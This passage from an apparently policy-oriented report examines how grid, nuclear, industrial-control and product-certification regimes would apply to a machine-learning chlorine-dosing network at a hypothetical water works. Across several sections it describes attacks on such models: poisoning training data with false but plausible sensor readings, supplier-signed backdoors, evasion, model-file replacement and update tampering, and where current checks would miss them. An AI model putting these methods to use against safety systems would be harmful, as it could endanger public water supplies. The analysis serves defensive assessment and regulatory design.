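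The configuration standard now in force, CIP-010-4, requires a baseline, a record of how a system should be set up. It lists the operating system or firmware, the installed software, any custom software, the open network ports and the security patches. MRO, one of the regional bodies that monitor compliance, covers each item in its guide to an earlier version of the standard. The operator itself authorises any departure from the baseline, without needing permission from NERC or FERC.

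Several duties have fixed time limits. myctrl.tools' *CIP-010-4 1.3* and *CIP-010-4 2.1*, which reproduce parts of the standard, give the limits for updating and checking the baseline. The limits for patching come from a companion standard, CIP-007-6, which The Art of Service's *NERC CIP NERCCIP-5* summarises.

| Duty | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Update the baseline after a change | Within 30 calendar days of completing the change |
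| Check for unauthorised changes to the baseline | At least every 35 calendar days |
| Assess whether newly released security patches apply | At least every 35 calendar days |
| Install an applicable patch, or plan how to reduce the risk without it | Within 35 calendar days of the assessment |
| Actively test high-impact systems for vulnerabilities | At least every 36 months |
| Review the plan for managing supplier risk | At least every 15 months |

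These limits suit learned components less well than ordinary software, where a supplier finds a flaw and publishes a patch. If researchers discover a new way to mislead a type of neural network, the supplier may have no patch to offer, which would leave the operator with nothing to review in its 35-day assessment.

A separate standard, CIP-013, covers supplier risk. It requires an operator's purchasing process to address how a supplier will report security incidents, disclose known vulnerabilities and coordinate remote access, and how the operator can verify that software is genuine and unaltered. FERC has since ordered NERC to address further supply-chain risks and to extend the existing standards to more network-connected equipment. NERC has 18 months from the order's effective date to propose the changes.

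In March 2026, FERC (2026) also approved 11 revised standards to accommodate virtualisation, in which several simulated computers share the same hardware. They take effect in 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). The law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026) that cloud services may then bring additional supplier duties, which would affect a company that retrains models in the cloud.

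Another standard approved that month, CIP-003-11, requires operators to authenticate remote users of low-impact systems. FERC (2026) explains that the concern is a coordinated attack on many small systems, each of which would do little damage if compromised alone. An attacker could mount such an attack through a supplier that retrained models for hundreds of small sites, and authentication would not stop a malicious update sent from the supplier's genuine account.

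### What the regulators have said about AI

In September 2024 the NRC and its British and Canadian counterparts published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It contains principles and no binding requirements. It advises developers to build on existing safety and security engineering, and to take more care the more serious a failure would be and the less humans are involved in the system's actions. By that measure, a model that doses water automatically, as at K-water, needs closer scrutiny than one whose recommendations an operator can decline. The paper also discusses designing the surrounding system and managing a model throughout its life, but it does not define a pass-or-fail test for models.

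The NRC's June 2026 proposal does not mention AI in its discussion of cybersecurity, and AI is not the subject of FERC's March approvals. For now, a nuclear plant or grid operator that wants to install a machine-learning component has to work out how rules written for conventional software apply to it.

### A model file, its data and its supplier

Classification under the nuclear rule depends first on what the component does. A network that controls chlorine in cooling water could be support equipment for a safety function, which would make the computer that runs it a critical digital asset. The grid standards are also based on function, but NERC's definition adds a time limit, covering devices whose failure or misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes. A model that switches equipment automatically would probably meet that definition. A solar forecast like the one NESO uses in Britain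 might not if staff use it only to plan reserves hours ahead, even though a manipulated forecast could leave the grid short of power.

The table assumes that the component falls within the rules.

| Item | Nuclear plant | Grid operator |
|---|---|---|
| Model file | The rule protects both software and data, so it covers the file either way. The licensee must evaluate a new version before using it. | The baseline lists software and its versions. If the operator treats the parameters as data, it might not record a new version. |
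| Training data | The rule protects the integrity of data on systems the licensee has identified. Whether it covers a copy at the supplier is unclear. | The baseline has no obvious place for it. Confidentiality rules may apply if the data would help an attacker. |
| Remote retraining service | The licensee could treat the service as support equipment. One-way network barriers around the most sensitive systems would normally prevent direct delivery of an update. | Duties on supplier risk and remote access apply. They do not require anyone to inspect how the supplier trains the model. |

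Grid operators could close the gap over model files with little effort by recording a cryptographic hash of the parameters in the baseline. A hash is a short value calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The 35-day check would then catch an unauthorised replacement, although an attacker could have more than a month before anyone noticed. The check would not reveal poisoned training data, because the file would still be the one the supplier meant to send.

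NERC's newer CIP-015-1 standard might help with the delay. It concerns the monitoring of traffic inside a network, so it uses "baseline" in a different sense, as *A Tale of Two Baselines* (Public Utilities Fortnightly, 2025) points out. Monitoring could reveal an unexpected connection to the computer that holds the model, but it would show nothing unusual if the update came through the normal channel at the normal time.

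### The value and cost of looking at each site

An on-site inspection can uncover things that no product test would reveal. At a nuclear plant, an inspector can check whether a visitor could reach the sensor that feeds a model, or whether a barrier in the network diagram exists in the building. Such checks matter especially for evasion attacks. The CIP standards for the grid are easier to apply at scale because every operator has the same duties and deadlines, but an operator could meet every deadline while running a model that is easy to mislead.

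Repeating the work at each site is expensive, and the nuclear industry's petition to shorten the list of assets suggests that licensees find it burdensome. The shared templates reduce the work because a new plant does not have to invent its controls and the NRC's reviewers know what to expect. Each plant must still identify its assets, justify substitute controls and evaluate modifications, and little of that work transfers to another site.

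The United States has fewer than 60 nuclear plants, all with specialist staff and regular inspections by a regulator, but roughly 50,000 community water systems, many of them very small. A nuclear-style review of every water system would be unaffordable, and few small systems could prepare the documents. Site visits to small systems would have to be short and concentrate on the few local facts that determine whether an attack could cause harm, such as who has access to the sensors, how software updates arrive and what limits the chemical dose.

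## Industrial control systems: reusable security levels and guidance on AI

IEC 62443 is a series of international standards for the security of industrial control systems. It goes further than the aviation and nuclear regimes in separating what a supplier can prove once from what each site must work out. An outside body can check a product against published technical requirements, and every buyer can use the result. Each site then decides how much protection it needs and shows that it has used the product's features to provide that protection.

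The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) develops the ISA/IEC 62443 series with a committee of the International Society of Automation (ISA). The standards began in industrial automation, and the energy sector has since adopted them. ISAGCA's *Security Lifecycles in the ISA/IEC 62443 Series* (2020), a white paper from an alliance that ISA runs, describes two separate life cycles. One covers the product while the supplier designs, tests and supports it. The other covers the system a facility builds from such products, from the first risk assessment to decommissioning.

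The standards assign duties to roles, and one company can hold several. At the invented water works, the company that supplies the dosing network would be a product supplier because it sells software, and probably also a maintenance service provider because it sends a new version each quarter. The water works is the asset owner and stays accountable for the cybersecurity risk, no matter how much of the work it outsources.

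### Zones, conduits and foundational requirements

The owner first chooses the system to assess and makes an initial risk assessment. It then divides the system into zones, which are sets of equipment grouped by risk. Communication between zones runs through conduits. If the initial risk is higher than the owner will tolerate, the owner assesses each zone and conduit in more detail. The owner then approves the resulting requirements, which come with a written record of assumptions and constraints.

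The technical requirements fall under seven headings, which the series calls foundational requirements:

1. Identification and authentication control establishes who or what is connecting.
2. Use control limits what each user or device may do.
3. System integrity protects software, data and messages from unauthorised changes.
4. Data confidentiality keeps stored and transmitted information from outsiders.
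5. Restricted data flow confines traffic between zones to approved routes.
6. Timely response to events covers the records and alerts that let staff react to an attack.
7. Resource availability keeps essential functions running during an attack or a failure.

Each heading contains several requirements, many with enhancements that apply only at higher security levels. For requirement 5.1, on separating networks, *Compliance & Risks*, a page by the security company Trend Micro, lists one enhancement for level 2, a second for level 3 and a third for level 4. A system that aims for level 4 under all seven headings must meet at least 100 requirements.

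### Security levels

The four levels describe the attacker that a system should withstand. ISAGCA's white paper defines them as follows.

| Level | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or coincidental violation, with no deliberate attack | – | – | – |
| 2 | Simple | Low | Generic | Low |
| 3 | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to industrial control | Moderate |
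| 4 | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to industrial control | High |

The same scale describes three things. The capability level is the security a product can provide when configured properly. The target level is the security a zone needs, according to the owner's risk assessment. The achieved level is the security the zone actually has. A zone with a target level of 3 might achieve only level 1, even with a controller capable of level 3, because the installer never switched on the controller's access controls.

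These distinctions make the requirements reusable. A product has the same capability level wherever it is installed, but its certificate cannot establish the target and achieved levels, which depend on the site.

IEC explains that the security level of a zone or conduit is a vector of seven levels, one for each foundational requirement. One zone might have the vector (3,3,3,1,2,1,3), where the fourth number is low because confidentiality matters little there. Another might need only (2,2,2,0,1,1,0). Unless a product reaches level 3 for all seven requirements, a supplier that advertises it as "level 3" leaves out most of the information a buyer needs.

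Old equipment often lacks the features that the higher levels require. The standards let a site meet a requirement through a compensating countermeasure, such as a locked cabinet around a controller that has no password. Plants with decades-old equipment can therefore still use the method, but someone has to judge each substitute on site, much as NRC inspectors do at nuclear plants.

### What the certificates cover

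Different parts of the series support different certificates.

| Object of the certificate | Part of IEC 62443 | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier's development process | 4-1 | Whether a particular product is secure |
| A component, such as a controller or a software application | 4-2 | How the buyer configures and connects it |
| A control system made of several components | 3-3 | The same, for a larger product |
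| A service provider's procedures | 2-4 | Whether it follows them at a given site |
| A site in operation or ready for it | 2-1, 2-4, 3-2 and 3-3 | Other sites |

IECEE, the IEC's conformity assessment system, issues these certificates for every object in the table except the site. The company exida issues them for at least some of the same objects. ISASecure, a programme owned by ISA, certifies components and systems and has recently added sites.

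Applicants have considerable freedom under the IECEE scheme. *Security certification experience for industrial cyberphysical systems using Common Criteria and IEC* (Hohenegger, Krummeck and colleagues) describes a research project that put railway, subway and electricity-grid equipment through assessments. The applicant chose which requirements to include, and the assessor marked each one as passed, failed or not evaluated. The certificate listed the requirements the applicant had met and applied to one version of the product at the time of the assessment.

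In the railway pilot, the supplier used this freedom to mark wireless access as not applicable, since the platform has no wireless devices. It also marked physical tamper resistance as not implemented, on the grounds that customers must secure their own premises. That is a reasonable division of labour, but a buyer has to read the annex to find out which duties have become its own. The assessment was substantial, with security specialists spending ten working days trying to break into the railway equipment. The applicants could reuse many documents from earlier safety certifications.

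#### Certification of a whole site

Until recently, owners had no common way to show that a working plant met the standards. When ISA announced the site scheme in 2025, it said owners had relied on internal policies and outside audits that varied from site to site. The scheme took effect on 17 February 2026, according to ISASecure's *Automation and Control System Security Assurance (ACSSA) Certification*.

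An owner can choose between an inspection and a certification, which apply the same criteria. An inspection ends with a report and a letter confirming that the evaluation took place, even if the report lists faults. A certification ends with a pass and a certificate valid for three years, during which the certifier carries out periodic surveillance. The registration fee is $1,000 for an inspection and $3,000 for a certificate, and the evaluator presumably charges separately.

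When evaluating a site, the evaluator can accept a suitable product certificate as evidence that a controller has the necessary capabilities, and go straight to checking how the owner uses them. A maintenance company's certificate can help in the same way, although the evaluator may ask for more evidence about the company's work at that plant. Of the arrangements covered so far, this one comes closest to separating conditions that a supplier meets once from checks repeated at each site.

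Under the scheme, the owner decides what the evaluation includes, and lists the zones, the equipment under control and the service providers in the template from ISASecure's *Evaluation planning for the asset owner*. A works could leave its learned dosing network outside the boundary and still display a certificate, so a regulator would have to read the scope. The owner must also be fully accountable for managing, operating and maintaining all hardware and software inside the boundary. A works would have trouble claiming this accountability if its supplier could replace the dosing network remotely without asking. The supplier's own training computers would lie outside the boundary, and the evaluator would assess them only through the requirements for service providers.

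### A security level for the dosing network

The hypothetical water works could divide its equipment into four zones. The forecasting zone holds the sensors for incoming water and the computer that runs the network. The pump zone holds the limiter and the dosing pump. The exchange zone has a single server, through which new versions arrive and operating records leave. The fourth zone is the business network, which handles billing and email.

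If the limiter and the pump are in their own zone, an attacker who takes over the network's computer can propose any dose but still has to get past the limiter. With everything in one zone, the same attacker might send commands directly to the pump.

Teaching notes from LMU Munich (2026) recommend level 2 as a baseline for industry and level 3 as the typical requirement for water, energy and chemical plants. This is a teacher's rule of thumb, and a strict reading of the definitions might require a higher level. The notes associate level 3 with activists and organised crime and level 4 with states, and US agencies have already found state-sponsored groups inside American infrastructure. In practice, a target of level 3 for a municipal works is a compromise between the threat and the budget.

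The table sets a target for the forecasting zone. The numbers are a judgement, and another assessor could defend different ones.

| Foundational requirement | Target | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Identification and authentication | 3 | Staff and the supplier both need access, some of it remote |
| Use control | 3 | The network needs to read sensors and propose a dose, and nothing else |
| System integrity | 3 | A changed model file or message changes the dose |
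| Data confidentiality | 2 | Water readings alone would justify 1, but stolen parameters make evasion easier |
| Restricted data flow | 3 | The update channel is a route in from outside |
| Timely response to events | 2 | The limiter and downstream checks give staff some time |
| Resource availability | 2 | The plant can return to conventional control if the network stops |

The resulting vector is (3,3,3,2,3,2,2). Only the fourth number is clearly higher than it would be for a conventional controller. The last number depends on the site. A small plant with nobody on duty at night might need a 3, because it could not count on a quick return to manual dosing.

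Conduits also need targets, and a second set of notes from LMU (2026) advises setting each conduit's target at or above the highest target of the zones it connects. The link that delivers new versions of the network would therefore need strong protection at all times, even though the supplier uses it only four times a year.

#### What protects the model file

Most of the protection comes from the system integrity heading. ELOT's *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), a draft European amendment to the component standard, lists five of its requirements:

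- communication integrity
- protection from malicious code
- verification that security functions work
- software and information integrity
- input validation

The draft would change the wording of all five, so suppliers may soon face somewhat different tests.

Communication integrity protects a new version in transit from the supplier, and software and information integrity protects the file after it arrives. The second requirement also covers information, so it applies even if the works treats the parameters as data. Use control limits who can replace the file, and confidentiality measures make the file harder to copy.

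A certified capability can still need work at the site. The Civil Infrastructure Platform, an open-source project, provides base software for industrial products. The software logs changes to protected files, but the project's published assessment documents say that users should monitor the log and create their own notifications. If the works buys a product built on this software and never sets up an alert, the log will record tampering without warning staff.

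Together, the requirements deal well with three of the attacks described earlier: replacing the parameters, tampering with updates and copying the file. They do much less about a backdoor that the supplier has unknowingly signed. A certificate for the supplier's development process would help a little. Part 4-1 requires change control, audit logs and repeatable testing, which a supplier could apply to retraining, but a model with a backdoor can pass the tests if none of them contains the trigger.

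### False but plausible sensor values

The hardest threat for this method is a false reading that looks normal. Suppose an intruder runs a hose of clean water into the pipe that supplies the sensors. The sensors correctly report clean water, in authenticated messages with values inside the usual range. The network forecasts a low demand for chlorine and proposes a small dose. The limiter allows the dose because it only stops overdoses. Poorly disinfected water then leaves the plant, even though every device in the zone meets its target security level.

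At least one assessment of the input validation requirement left this case untested. According to CIP's documents, the assessor checked the requirement by fuzzing four network protocols, which means sending large amounts of malformed data to see whether the software fails. This is a sensible test for ordinary software, but a false turbidity reading is well formed, so a component could pass the test and still act on the reading.

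The intruder could also use the same hose to poison the training data. If the intruder used it for a few hours every week, the false readings would enter the quarterly records together with the doses and chlorine measurements from those hours. Integrity controls would then protect both the false and the true records from alteration.

IEC 62443 allows a works to deal with this. The risk assessment could identify the sample pipe as a weak point, and the works could lock the room, add a second sensor elsewhere or, after dosing, measure the chlorine residual with an instrument that the network does not use. But these measures depend on the local assessment, and nothing in the component standard would alert an assessor who didn't think of the hose.

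#### Where zero trust changes the assessment

Zero trust is a security approach that assumes an attacker is already inside the network and gives no device access merely because of its network location. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (April 2026), written with four other US departments and agencies, applies the approach to industrial systems and says it aligns with IEC 62443. The guidance does not discuss AI, but applying it would change a few parts of the dosing network's assessment.

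It recommends read and write permissions for individual data points inside controllers. The network's computer could then read turbidity and write a proposed dose, but could not write the limiter's maximum. This is more precise use control than a permission for the whole device, and an assessor can test it by attempting the forbidden write.

CISA also prioritizes digital signatures over encryption for most traffic inside a control network. An expired certificate can stop encrypted communication and therefore the plant, whereas signed messages remain readable. This supports setting a higher target for integrity than for confidentiality at the water works. Data that enters or leaves the control network should still be encrypted, including the training records and new versions of the neural network.

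The guide is less helpful against the hose. It suggests monitoring the timing of messages to detect spoofing, because a device that suddenly transmits too often may be an impostor. This could expose false messages injected into the network, but not the hose, because the sensors at the works would still transmit on schedule. The guide also suggests defining a range of valid behaviour and raising an alarm when readings fall outside it. A rule that turbidity cannot halve in a minute would catch an intruder who opened the tap quickly, but one who opened it slowly could avoid setting off the alarm.

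Statistical detectors can look for subtler inconsistencies, although researchers have also found ways to attack them. They also raise false alarms, which are a problem even without an attacker. A detector that checks the readings every five minutes makes 288 checks a day. If 1% of those checks raise a false alarm, staff will see almost three a day and more than 1,000 a year. With one real attack a year, only about one alarm in a thousand would be genuine, and few operators would still be investigating alarms carefully when it came.

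### The joint guidance on AI

IEC 62443 is strong on conventional protection and says little about whether a model's answer deserves trust. The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its eight partner agencies starts from that second problem. It has four principles:

1. Understand AI, including its risks, its secure development and the training that staff will need.
2. Consider whether AI suits the task, and manage the data, suppliers and integration work that come with it.
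3. Establish governance and assurance, with clear responsibilities, audits and testing.
4. Build oversight and fail-safe practices into the AI and the systems around it.

At this level the principles are too broad to certify, but the text under each heading is more specific.

Operators should keep an inventory of AI components and the equipment that depends on them. They should also log inputs and outputs, and record the AI under an identity separate from that of any person or ordinary machine. The agencies advise caution with AI that controls equipment directly, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices. They recommend adding points where a human has to intervene, and say that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in operational technology.

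Human approval is a weak safeguard if operators accept almost everything, as in Pima County. The agencies warn that reliance on AI can also erode manual skills, and they recommend training staff to check the AI against other sensors and their own senses. For example, an operator who compared the turbidity display with the river might well discover the hose.

**Fail-safes.** Every process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should set thresholds for when to revert, and safety procedures should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. This fallback works well when the network stops or produces absurd values. In the hose attack, the proposed dose would look normal and would not trigger a threshold on the network's output, so the threshold would have to use a measurement the intruder had not tampered with, such as the residual after dosing.

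Owners should know where their training data is, keep it under their own control and find out how suppliers can access it, including from abroad. The agencies prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out and the AI system has no standing connection back in. They also note that process readings normally lose their value quickly but may keep it much longer inside a model trained on them. This is another reason for the higher confidentiality target at the water works, since a copied model could reveal how the plant operates.

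Contracts should require suppliers to state which AI features a product contains, where the models are hosted and how the supplier uses the operator's data. Operators should ask for a software bill of materials (a list of the software's components) and ask whether the product works without a constant internet connection. They should also keep control over switching AI features off. Suppliers should tell customers if they find signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. This would address weaknesses that have no patch, which the grid's patching rules don't cover.

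### Which advice an assessor could check

A condition is checkable if two competent assessors would usually reach the same answer from the same evidence. Some of the agencies' advice already meets that test, some would meet it if it specified a number, and some probably never will.

| Advice | Could it become a condition? | How an assessor might check it |
|---|---|---|
| Revert to conventional or manual control | Yes | Switch the AI off during a trial and watch the process |
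| Push data out, with no standing connection in | Yes | Inspect the network and attempt a connection |
| Log inputs and outputs under a separate identity | Yes | Trace one past decision through the log |
| Let the operator disable AI features | Yes | Read the contract and try the control |
| Have suppliers disclose improper AI behaviour | Partly | Read the contract, which needs a deadline and a definition of "improper" |
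| Set thresholds for abandoning the AI | Partly | Check the thresholds, which each site has to choose and justify |
| Keep a human in the loop | Partly | Check what independent information the human has, and how much time |
| Test the AI before production use | Partly | Review the results, once someone has defined which attacks and what pass mark |
| Use explainable AI where possible | No, at present | The agencies themselves call it an open question whether the tools are adequate |
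| Understand AI's unique risks | No | Training records show attendance and little else |

The conditions in the upper rows concern the equipment and contracts around the model, so they can stay the same when the supplier retrains it, and the same wording could serve many sites. The advice on testing concerns the model more directly and is much harder to specify precisely. The agencies recommend moving from simple simulations to realistic equipment and only then to production, with regular attempts to attack the system, but do not say how strong those attacks should be.

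The guidance gives the example of a fictional company that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. One of its requirements limits data collection to 80% of network bandwidth, which an engineer can measure. Another says that erroneous alarms should be "rare", which the supplier could read as one a month and the operator as one a year. The company's targets for success, such as 25% less downtime, are all measurable, but they are commercial, and an assessor could not use them to judge whether someone could manipulate the predictions.

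Existing standards fill only part of the gap. The agencies point operators to documents from ETSI, a European standards body, including baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems. But they also note that current international AI standards mostly suit office and business computing, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards of industrial plants. For now, an owner would have to combine IEC 62443 for the zone, an AI standard written for other settings, and its own judgement about the sensors.

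The agencies also tell operators to keep refining their models with new operating data. This is good practice against drift, but it complicates certification because the component certificates that Hohenegger and colleagues describe apply to one version of a product, and every refinement produces another.

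## Certificates tied to one version, and the problem of retraining

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. Its method for writing a requirement once and using it for many products is more explicit than those in the regimes for aircraft, nuclear plants or the grid. However, each certificate applies to one version of a product, and a learned component may get a new version every few months.

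ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, wrote in its draft *Cybersecurity Certification* (2020) that the standard has worked particularly well for chips and smart cards, including those in passports, bank cards and lorry tachographs. The draft became the EU's certification scheme, EUCC.

### Protection profiles and security targets

A protection profile is a named set of security requirements for a class of product, such as payment terminals, and is independent of any manufacturer's design. A security target is the equivalent document for one product. It states the threats the product should withstand and the requirements the manufacturer claims it meets. If two manufacturers base their security targets on the same profile, a buyer can compare their terminals fairly easily.

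The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), which sets the rules of EUCC, requires a laboratory to evaluate whether the profile itself is complete, consistent, technically sound and effective for its purpose. A weak profile would weaken every certificate based on it, so the certifier must be a public body or a private body with the national authority's approval for that specific profile. The profile's certificate can last for the profile's whole lifetime, while a product's certificate normally lasts five years at most.

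This would suit waterworks well, because one profile for learned dosing components could serve many suppliers, each writing a security target for its own product. But the EU's recommended list, which the Commission updated in December 2025, includes no such profile. It covers smart cards and similar devices, hardware in protective enclosures, and trusted execution environments (isolated areas of a processor). A supplier could still apply without a profile by defining its own security target, but buyers would have to read that target closely to judge what the certificate was worth.

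Common Criteria also has a gap for cryptography, similar to the one for learned components. ENISA notes that the standard does not cover the inherent quality of cryptographic algorithms, and that a certification scheme that needs such an assessment must arrange it separately. A profile for dosing networks could likewise cover access, updates and logging, and leave the model's resistance to manipulation to a separate assessment. However, cryptographers have agreed lists of algorithms they consider sound, and no equivalent list exists for models.

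### What the evaluators examine

Under EUCC, the applicant submits the product with its security target and supporting evidence. An accredited laboratory tests the product and looks for exploitable weaknesses. A certification body then reviews the findings and decides whether to issue the certificate. Manufacturers may not assess their own products.

The search for weaknesses has five levels of rigour. Levels 1 and 2 lead to a certificate marked "substantial", and levels 3 to 5 to one marked "high". Levels 4 and 5 are normally open only to products, such as smart cards, for which evaluators already have a specific method. For other products, the national authority must accept that the case is exceptional and approve a proposed method. A supplier of dosing networks would therefore have trouble getting the most rigorous certificate, however good its product was.

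The certificate covers what the laboratory examined, which the scheme calls the target of evaluation and which may be all or part of the product. The manufacturer must ensure that the products it sells under the certificate are "strictly identical" to the certified one. The accompanying report must list the version number of every evaluated component, the settings the laboratory used, and the assumptions about the product's surroundings.

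These restrictions follow from how evaluators work. A laboratory that tests version 3.1 with remote access switched off has no evidence about version 3.2, or about version 3.1 with remote access switched on. Either might well be just as secure, but someone would have to show it.

One recent change could help suppliers whose models differ between sites. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) lets certification bodies certify a product series, meaning products from one applicant that share a functional basis but may differ in hardware or software. The certification body decides case by case. A supplier could argue that systems at 20 waterworks form a series if they run the same program with different parameters. The certification body might reply that the parameters determine the dose, so evidence from one site shows little about another.

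### Patches under EUCC

When a manufacturer changes a certified product and wants to keep the certificate, it sends the certification body an impact analysis report. The report describes each change, the evidence it affects and its effect on the product's assurance. The certification body then decides whether the change is minor or major.

Under the 2025 amendment, a change is major if it "may adversely impact" the assurance expressed in the certificate. Otherwise it is minor, and the certification body adds a maintenance report to the existing certificate. A major change requires re-evaluation, but the laboratory can reuse results that still apply. Several minor changes can add up to a major one. The European Commission warns that a bug fix may be unpredictable enough to count as major even if it affects only one aspect of the product.

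A manufacturer can avoid some of the delay by having its patching procedure evaluated along with the product. It may then install certain patches first and send in the paperwork within five working days.

| Type of patch | What the manufacturer does | What happens to the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Affects only functions outside the target of evaluation | Installs the patch and reports it | It stays the same |
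| Makes a minor change of a kind agreed in advance | Installs the patch and sends it to the laboratory for review | The certification body updates its report and may issue a new version of the certificate |
| Fixes a confirmed vulnerability with critical effects | Sends the patch for re-evaluation and may install it in the meantime | The certification body reviews it afterwards |

A major change that fixes a newly discovered but non-critical vulnerability does not qualify, and has to go through the ordinary review.

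None of these routes suits the quarterly update at the water works. The supplier could leave the parameters outside the target of evaluation and would only have to report each new version, but the certificate would not cover how the network chooses a dose. If the supplier included them, it would have to convince the certification body that retraining could not reduce assurance. That is difficult to show before testing the new version, so most retraining would probably count as major. The critical route is for confirmed vulnerabilities, and a gradual loss of accuracy does not clearly count as one.

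### Patches under FIPS 140-3

The US and Canadian governments run a narrower scheme, the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), which checks cryptographic modules against the FIPS 140-3 standard. These modules are the hardware or software that encrypts data and checks digital signatures. The water works would use one to verify that a new version of the network came from its supplier. US federal agencies must use validated modules wherever they need cryptography to protect sensitive information.

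The two governments started the programme in 1995. Before then, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2024), each government office had to assess encryption products itself, without standard requirements. Manufacturers had to support every assessment. Water works would repeat this arrangement if each investigated the same dosing network separately.

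The programme writes its requirements in three parts, a format that would also suit learned components. The assertion is a statement that must be true of the module, the vendor evidence is what the manufacturer must supply to support it, and the test evidence is what the tester must do to check it. For the dosing network, an assertion might be that the component refuses any parameter file without a valid signature. The supplier would document how the check works, and the tester would submit an unsigned file and a file with one altered number and confirm that the component rejects both. Assertions about who may install a model are easy to write this way, but nobody could write the test for an assertion that no false sensor reading can mislead the network.

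Independent laboratories test the modules, and government reviewers check the laboratories' reports before issuing a validation. NIST acknowledges that organisations should patch modules promptly, but that a patch can void a configuration's validation.

The programme has separate routes for different kinds of change, including changes irrelevant to security, new operating environments and fixes for publicly listed vulnerabilities. Under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, a fix for a listed vulnerability went through a faster process and NIST waived its fee, according to *Zen, or the Art of FIPS Certificate Maintenance* (2020), an article by the testing laboratory atsec. A module needed an entirely new validation if more than 30% of it had changed in ways that mattered for security.

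A percentage like that would make little sense for a learned component, because retraining could change every parameter slightly and barely affect the forecasts, or change only a few parameters and introduce a backdoor.

#### How long manufacturers wait

NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) had 182 entries on 24 November 2026 and displayed 174 of them. It gave the date each displayed module had reached its current stage, but no average waiting time. Twelve of the displayed modules were waiting for a review to begin. Eight had been at that stage for less than a month. The other four, all storage drives from SK hynix, had been there since 2025, one of them since August of that year. NIST may not be responsible for the delay, because the laboratory has to pay a fee before the review can start. About 65 of the displayed modules were waiting for a laboratory to respond to comments or resubmit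 documents.

The wait for a review seems to have become much shorter. Lawlor (2025), presenting for the testing laboratory Lightship Security, counted 236 modules in process in September 2025 and reported that the programme aimed to cut the queue to six months by the end of that year and eliminate it by mid-2026. The list had fallen to 217 entries by 10 August 2026, according to the *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026) from sec-certs, a site that archives the official lists. The programme missed its target, but most modules now waiting for a review joined that queue only recently.

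The whole process still takes a long time. One module waited at least 250 days for its review and reached the final stage in May 2026, after at least 341 days (sec-certs, *Intel FNIC Control Plane Cryptographic Module*). A Fortinet wireless access point waited at least 183 days and was still at the comment stage after 348 (sec-certs, *FortiAP Access Points with FortiAP 7.4*). A more recent case is somewhat better. SafeLogic submitted a module on 19 May 2026 (Archer, 2026, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*), and it was at the comment stage on 24 November, 189 days later.

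If each new version of the dosing network took 341 days to approve, the supplier would have three later versions ready before the first was approved. Even at SafeLogic's pace, it would have two. Both figures are based on full reviews of cryptographic modules, and a well-designed process for small model updates could be much faster. But it would need to take well under three months to be useful to a works that retrains quarterly.

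### Why a model is harder than a chip or a patch

An engineer who replaces a chip can test the new one against its specification. If the voltages, timing and functions match, the rest of the device should behave as before. Common Criteria uses this separation between components in composite evaluation, which lets a laboratory examining a smart card rely on an earlier certificate for the chip inside it.

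Patched code is less predictable, but reviewers can compare the old and new programs line by line, find the functions that changed and identify the other functions that use them. If a patch changes only the check on incoming passwords, a reviewer can concentrate on logging in and probably leave the display software alone. This approach can miss problems because functions sometimes affect each other through shared memory or timing. That is presumably why the Commission treats some small fixes as major changes.

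A reviewer can learn almost nothing from comparing the old and new parameters. In a typical neural network, no parameter is reserved for one kind of water, and training can adjust all of them at once to improve the overall fit. New records about one situation can therefore change the forecasts for another.

Even a model with only two parameters shows the effect. Suppose a works forecasts chlorine demand from turbidity using a straight line fitted by least squares, the method that makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. At turbidities of 1, 2 and 3 units, the works has recorded demands of 1, 2 and 3 mg per litre. The best line is:

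demand = turbidity

The works then adds one new record, a demand of 2 mg per litre at a turbidity of 4. The best line becomes:

demand = 1 + 0.4 × turbidity

The forecast for clear water, at a turbidity of 1, rises from 1.0 to 1.4 mg per litre, even though the new record was for cloudy water. At a turbidity of 3, the forecast falls from 3.0 to 2.2, which would leave that water with too little chlorine. A reviewer can see these changes easily in a model with two parameters, but with a network of thousands, the reviewer would have to run the new version on many inputs and compare the results.

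Retraining does not invalidate the evidence about the limiter, the signature check and the barriers between networks, so the supplier would have to repeat only the tests of the model's behaviour.

### Fewer errors, but new ones

A supplier will usually justify a new version by showing that it makes fewer errors. Suppose the old version gets 100 of 10,000 test cases wrong and the new version gets 80 wrong. With 20% fewer errors, the new version would pass most acceptance tests, but 40 of its 80 errors may be on cases that the old version got right.

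| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,860 | 40 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 40 |

The new version has corrected 60 errors and introduced 40. Whether this is an improvement depends on which errors they are. If the 60 were slight overdoses in ordinary weather and the 40 are underdoses after storms, the works would be better off with the old version. The new errors are also harder for operators to catch, because once they have learned where a model is unreliable, they tend to trust it elsewhere.

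The supplier can find these cases only by running both versions on the same large set of inputs. A random sample of 100 of the 10,000 cases has about a two-in-three chance of missing all 40 new errors. With a sample of 1,000, the chance falls below 2%. Even the full set contains only cases that someone thought to collect, and an attacker would look for others.

Yan and colleagues call such a case a "negative flip" in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2021). They reduced negative flips in image classifiers by training the new version to agree with the old one, giving extra weight to cases the old one got right. A supplier of dosing networks could try the same technique, but a new version that imitates the old one might also inherit a backdoor from it.

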